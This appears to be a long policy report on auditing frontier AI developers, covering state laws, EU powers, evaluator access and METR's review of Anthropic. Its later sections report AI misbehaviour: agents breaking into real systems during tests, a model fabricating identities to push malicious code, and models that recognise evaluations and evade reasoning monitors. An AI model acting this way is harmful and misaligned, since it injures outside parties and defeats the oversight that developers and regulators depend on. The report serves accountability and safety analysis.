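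After doing poorly in inspections, KPMG tried to improve its record by using confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. People it hired from the board brought or obtained these lists. Auditors have a few weeks after signing an opinion to complete their files, and KPMG staff used that time to go over the listed audits again. In January 2018, US prosecutors charged several of those involved. The following year, KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which had also found that KPMG auditors cheated on training exams.

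The affair resembles the case of the American counties where the air was cleaner on sampling days. Each reopened file may have become more accurate, but it no longer represented KPMG's other audits. The affair also shows that a large firm cared enough about inspection results to take a serious legal risk to improve them.

### The board in 2026

Since the start of the second Trump administration, the SEC has cut the board's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY. In a May 2026 speech, *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*, he credited inspections with meaningful improvements but proposed to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control. Reviews of single audits would serve as "validation, rather than the core emphasis".

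This could make inspections more efficient, because one fault in a firm's training or supervision can affect hundreds of audits. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), inspectors would use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, and might inspect more audits than before. But a firm that knows its assessments will guide the inspectors has a reason to make them reassuring. JPMorgan also reviewed its own models, and its reviewers approved the one that understated the risk of the London Whale trades.

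The board may also stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, under a proposal reported in Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Although the board has retreated in some areas, it created five specialist enforcement units in November, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). Such units can punish bad auditors more effectively, but they will still depend on inspectors and informants to find those auditors.

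### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of every platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. An auditor can't have sold the platform other relevant services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

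No authority licenses these auditors or routinely re-examines their audit files. The European Commission investigates the platforms directly. It can demand documents, inspect offices and fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also demand information from the auditors.

The Commission opened an investigation into X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and sent the company its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the platforms published their first audits. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million on the same three grounds as in those findings: X sold "verified" check marks without meaningfully verifying who was behind an account, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data.

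The published audits therefore can't have prompted the case. Outsiders could also see all three problems, since anyone could buy a check mark or search the archive. An audit should add more on matters outsiders can't observe, such as how a platform's recommendation system chooses posts or whether managers ignored a warning about it. The case against X is a poor test of whether auditors would report these hidden problems.

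Platform auditors also have less clear standards to apply than financial auditors. The Act requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or to children, but does not define what level of risk counts as a failure. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor that adopts those benchmarks may honestly approve a platform that a stricter auditor would fail. To back-check the audits, Commission staff could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, but they would first need to agree on what counts as a correct result.

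### What inspection adds to reputation

An auditor's reputation suffers only if outsiders learn that an audit was bad. Before 2002, investors often learned this when the company went bankrupt, years after the auditor had signed off. The PCAOB's inspectors review audits of companies that are still healthy, and they can trace a deficiency to a particular team. This gives a partner with one very valuable client an incentive to audit carefully, which Andersen's reputation did not provide.

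Inspectors can also use a firm's concern for its reputation to encourage improvement. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) explains that criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. A PCAOB speech, *Looking to the Future*, described this secrecy as an incentive to improve. But it also keeps clients and investors from learning which firms had the problems. It is also unclear how much clients care, since research on how companies choose auditors found little sign that they valued the inspection reports.

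Reputation probably restrains platform auditors even less, because few people choose a social network based on who audited it. The same is probably true of New York's bias auditors. An inspector would have to put more pressure on both.

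## What do frontier AI laws require, and how would a breach come to light?

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California already requires these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union does not require independent audits either, but its regulator can demand documents and test models itself.

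### California and New York rely on companies' reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

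A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

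These thresholds leave companies far less room to decide for themselves whether the law covers them than New York City's hiring law does. Few companies have both the computing power and the revenue, so officials can probably guess most of them. But developers often keep secret how much computing power they used for a model, so outsiders may not know whether the law covers it.

It is harder to tell whether a company has followed its framework. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models in-house, but each company sets its own risk thresholds. A regulator therefore has to compare what a company does with what it promised, without seeing most of the relevant conduct.

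Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models, normally every three months. Anyone can check whether the developer has published the first set of summaries, but neither those nor the ones sent to the state prove that it ran the tests they describe.

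Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and caused $10 million of damage but hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

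Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, and it may review reports from the public. The law exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests, and the office won't begin publishing anonymised summaries until 2027.

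Employees may be the state's best source of information about hidden breaches. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it shares California's core requirements but lacks whistleblower protections. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register and help pay for the scheme, which is run by an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers,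 so it has experience examining companies but not AI models.

Summaries of the New York law disagree about its scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, which match the version the legislature passed in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the amended act's definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to California's.

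### What Illinois's auditors must check

Illinois adopted most of the same requirements and added an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and delays only the requirements for large developers to have a framework and an audit, which begin on January 1, 2028. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours therefore appears to begin in 2027, although the law firm Cooley gives 2028 as the start of the whole act.

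From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside body every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the result.

Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, who often filed false reports despite stricter rules on certification and rotation. The Illinois act doesn't name a body to approve auditors, require developers to rotate them or provide for back-checks.

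Illinois's auditors will have better legal access than New York City's bias auditors, who often depended on a vendor's goodwill. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the act. To protect secrets, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. Inspectors of financial audits rely on the auditor's working papers, so these restrictions could make it harder for anyone to re-examine an AI audit later.

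The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's method and the information the auditor reviewed.

The act limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. Auditors will probably look at how a company handles incidents, because its framework must cover this, but the act doesn't expressly require them to check whether the company reported every incident to the state.

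### What Illinois officials will see

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the act. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow.

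State officials don't automatically receive the full report. They can ask for access, but the act lets the developer show them a version with the same redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy.

However, if officials have an unredacted report or auditor's notes, the act exempts those documents from freedom-of-information requests. The legislature apparently expected that officials might sometimes obtain them, perhaps through a subpoena or lawsuit. Developers must keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, so it should still exist if a court orders its release.

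Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's hacking tests could let a model reach the internet. Details of the weakness might help an attacker, so the developer could have a lawful reason to remove them from the copy of the audit report it sends to the state. Officials might learn that the auditor had found a deviation but not have enough information to judge how dangerous it was.

The Illinois General Assembly provided money for administration, which New York City's department never received for its hiring law. The emergency agency will divide its costs among the large developers. The act doesn't set a staffing level or explicitly empower the agency to inspect a developer or question its employees. Each developer must name a contact for the agency's inquiries.

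From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners. The agency will also publish the names of those that file, so if a well-known developer is missing, officials can contact it. The agency can itself fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, after a hearing.

Only the attorney general can bring a case over more serious violations, such as skipping the audit, failing to report an incident or not following the company's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

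Illinois's act amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee, not just those on safety teams, who reports a violation of the act in good faith. Large developers must also send monthly updates to safety staff who use the anonymous internal channel.

### The European Union's powers to investigate

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

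A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send a framework and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They also agree to have independent evaluators test their models, though the code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. These tests are narrower than an audit of the company.

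The code's definition of an incident is broader than the American ones. For example, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if it injured no one.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to use its full enforcement powers over these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the office, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to risks.

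The AI Office therefore doesn't have to wait for a company to admit a problem, but it still needs staff who can decide what to ask for and understand the answer. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. Their work ranges from guidance to innovation policy, so only some of them can investigate a frontier model.

### Rules for auditors, and the threat from federal law

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. They may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the results.

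An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission and required the state to write minimum safety standards. Amendments on August 24 removed both, according to a letter from BSA, a software trade association that still opposed the bill. The final law gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

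The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, it will be illegal for unregistered auditors to audit the controls needed to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could still hope for a job afterwards.

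Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures, while BSA warned that they would fragment standards. The first Illinois audits could happen before California's register opens.

Virginia is studying whether to license AI auditors. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). In Congress, two legislators from different parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors that large developers hire. The discussion draft creates no duties, and it has no formal place in the legislative process until someone introduces it as a bill.

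Federal law could also override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. DLA Piper noted in July 2026 that there was no federal statute on the subject. In September, OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass national safety requirements.

All three states would let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Those audits would also have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit doesn't expressly do. This condition limits only what Illinois accepts voluntarily, so Congress could still override the act with a law that requires no audits.

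### How each regulator would learn of a breach

| Law | What the developer sends | Outside check | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of in-house risk | None required | Protected safety staff; incident reports from the public |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; registration details | None required | No whistleblower clause |
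| Illinois, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; regular summaries of in-house risk; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Protected staff; incident reports from the public |
| EU AI Act, with full enforcement since August 2026 | Notice of covered models; incident reports; model reports if it has signed the code | Outside model tests under the code; the AI Office's own evaluations | Companies using the model; scientific panel |

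Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability before staff use it widely in-house, but a team skips the test to meet a deadline. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, and no public document is missing, because the company hasn't released the model.

California would probably learn of this only from an employee. The state's law requires a summary of any assessment of in-house risk, so a company that made no assessment might have nothing to summarise. In Illinois, an auditor could notice that there was no record of the test. If the auditor finished in November and the developer took the full 30 days to send its redacted report, officials would find out in December, nine months after the breach. The AI Office could demand the test results at any time, but it would need a reason to ask about that model.

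### How problems came to light in 2026

Developers disclosed some incidents themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Journalists reported similar cases at other companies. In August 2026, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported an intrusion by a Meta model, and Meta confirmed it.

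In the best-known case, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The victim of an intrusion like this has its own logs and a reason to investigate, so the developer doesn't control all the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A less cooperative developer could have made the investigation much harder.

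California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

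The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has ruled on that accusation yet. If the accusation is true, California had trouble getting the facts from a company it could subpoena, even though the incident was already public. Officials would have had even less to work with if nobody had noticed the intrusion.

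In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, drew on public documents to allege that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and that the group said it had not done so. Because SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, the group could compare OpenAI's commitments with what it had published. The same method could not have shown whether a published assessment was true.

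The Federal Trade Commission also began an investigation in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, so it was at least partly following up on known problems. Subpoenas can also reveal new ones.

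Employees also spoke to journalists. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. These fears don't show that either company broke the law. The whistleblower clauses in SB 53 and the Illinois act protect reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but don't mention reports to the press.

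No audit rule for frontier developers was in force when these problems were discovered, so we can't tell from the year's events whether an auditor would have found them sooner. We can also infer little about how many breaches remain hidden, because most known cases involved either an outside victim or a gap in a public document.

Developers may have reported other incidents to California in confidence. If the state's first anonymised summary in 2027 includes incidents that were not already public, it will be the first public evidence that SB 53's reporting duty reveals problems that victims, watchdogs and journalists miss. If it includes no such incidents, perhaps few met the law's narrow definition, or developers failed to report those that did.

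## How much can an outside evaluator of a frontier AI developer see?

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to give their auditors the materials they reasonably need. Until then, private evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. In 2026, their access ranged from a single document to eleven weeks of interviews and internal data at Anthropic.

### What an evaluator would need to examine

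Suppose a developer claims that the AI agents it uses in-house could not do serious damage before someone stopped them. An evaluator would want to test the model, for example by asking it to break into a practice server. The training record would show whether the developer had trained the model on similar tests, in which case a good result might not carry over to real work. Deployment records would show which systems the agents can reach and how long staff have used the agents. The evaluator would also try to get past the safeguards, and would read the incident logs to see what had already got past them. Staff could explain things that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's decision to skip a test.

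Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort such checks by whether they concern the model, the systems around it or the company's governance. Tests of the model are the most direct, but their results go out of date fastest, because developers change their models and outsiders find new ways around the safeguards. Governance changes more slowly, and auditors can check it with established methods. Yet they found that outside checks of frontier developers mostly covered particular capabilities and safeguards, along with standard security certificates. They saw little evidence of outside checks on whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Following those frameworks is the main duty California now enforces.

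### What each level of access can establish

An evaluator with the most basic form of access can send the model requests and read its answers. One success can prove that the model is able to do something dangerous, but failures prove much less, because someone else might write better instructions or give the model better tools. Testing can also miss rare bad answers. If an evaluator runs n independent tests and sees no bad answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, it could be as high as about 1 in 3,300, which would mean about 300 bad answers a day from a model that handles a million similar requests daily.

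Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read that reasoning may find that a model refused a harmful request only because the request looked like a test. But the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, and some developers show outsiders only a summary.

An evaluator can use internal documents and interviews to learn things that no test of the model could show, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised. But the developer chooses what to hand over. The evaluator can partly compensate by asking several people about the same event and comparing their accounts with the logs.

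An evaluator who has the model's weights can retrain the model to find out what it could do without its safeguards, or study its internal activity for signs that its answers are misleading. Methods for interpreting that activity are still immature. The evaluator also can't learn from the weights who uses the model or how well the company guards it.

Evaluators need continuing access because their findings go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an evaluator who visits once a year could miss two or three of them. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse when those assumptions stopped holding.

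A single visit may also end before the company has fixed what the evaluator found. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has not verified this.

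### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
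| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit at either of the feasible levels could therefore miss deliberate deception, though it can still catch carelessness, wishful thinking and selective disclosure. But the financial auditors, pollution auditors and bank examiners in earlier cases had trouble mainly with parties that gained from a misleading figure. To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence that the company can't alter, like the satellite measurements of air pollution. Researchers are still developing ways to get such evidence about how a company trained a model or divided its computing power.

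### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes training metrics, the computing power used for each type of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

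METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. It would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR based the estimate partly on an index that combines many benchmark results. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

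The internal data changed what METR could conclude. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Records of computing power let METR rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to. For this question, records and interviews were more useful than access to the models would have been.

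Even so, the access left a lot of uncertainty. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that better data may not settle such disputes, because experts hold different assumptions about how AI research works.

The public can check much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A back-check of METR's work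 would therefore require a second evaluator with the same access.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result. But a company that can cancel a check partway through could use that power to stop one that is going badly.

### Two versions of the August risk report

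Anthropic's access terms let METR compare the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI as making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

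Brinsa reports that METR used the private version to work out that one internal indicator showed an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the early warning threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, and AI could plausibly be the reason. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had crossed it by November. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that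 it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two. Outsiders learned how the two versions differed about 12 weeks later, and only because Anthropic had let METR read both. This selective wording is much milder than the misreporting by polluters and banks, but a regulator who read only published summaries would have no reason to question it.

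### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented companies or unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves.

Developers treat evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, as a current problem in their own 2026 documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026) quotes this finding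 and adds that in some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. METR, an outside reviewer, worried in its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 that evaluation awareness might be weakening the company's alignment assessments, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to a summary by PulseAugur.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, makes a pass weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would misuse its access to a company's systems. Suppose also that a safe model always passes the test and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 10 percent of the time. If a dangerous model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous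 to about 2 percent. If it recognises the test half the time, and behaves well whenever it does, it will pass 55 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 12 percent. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 20 percent after a pass.

Repeating the test provides more evidence only if the model sometimes fails to detect that it is being tested. If every scenario contains the same clue, a thousand passes may provide little more evidence than one.

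A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, because a model trying to look safe would have no reason to fail. But a model that believes it is in a simulation might do things it would not do elsewhere. In the four Claude intrusions that Anthropic disclosed, the models discounted signs that the supposed simulation was real.

Evaluators with deeper access can reduce the problem. They can search a model's reasoning for mentions of a test, or compare its behaviour in tests with logs of its real work. If they have the weights, they can also try to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model behaves differently. An evaluator who can only send requests to the model can't use any of these methods.

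### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers choose today's private evaluators but don't always pay them. METR took no fee from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it used free computing credits, mostly to analyse data. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who depended on their clients for income, METR depends on developers mainly for access. K, the value of keeping the client in the earlier condition for an honest auditor (bD > K), is then the value of being invited back. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

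Anthropic's control over what METR published varied widely within a few weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review that METR conducted under older terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms for a new team of six METR staff inside Anthropic.

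| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff use them | No veto; can redact set categories, such as customer data and model architecture |

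The new terms should make later assessments easier to check, although "model architecture" might still cover some of what Anthropic removed in November. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed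 the member's work.

METR's published criticism is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. In May 2026, before it challenged the August report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a weak survey of its staff. However, this record covers only companies that agreed to a review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment early in 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A developer that expected a damaging report could have declined.

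Evaluators also need skill to make use of their access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Several evaluators with different skills could examine more than one could alone, but Anthropic would still have chosen all of them.

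### What state institutes can test

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST, have their own technical staff, so they can test a model for dangerous skills without relying on an evaluator that the developer chose. In late 2024, they published results from joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering hacking, biology and software development. The tests took place before the models were released, under voluntary agreements.

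The British institute's tests can reveal serious misconduct. Bot Mutiny reports that in one test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The case also shows that a realistic test can affect outsiders, although the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Neither institute began with the legal power to demand an unreleased model, so both depended on the developer's consent. They don't need consent to test models whose weights are public, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To check whether a developer followed its safety framework or reported its incidents, a government would also need investigators who can read company records.

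State and private evaluators also share some expertise. METR's website lists a partnership with the UK institute and technical assistance to the European AI Office. This helps officials learn quickly, but a mistake in METR's methods could also spread to the bodies that might otherwise catch it.

### Why developers limit access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use it, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

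The security concern is reasonable, since every evaluator with sensitive files is another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

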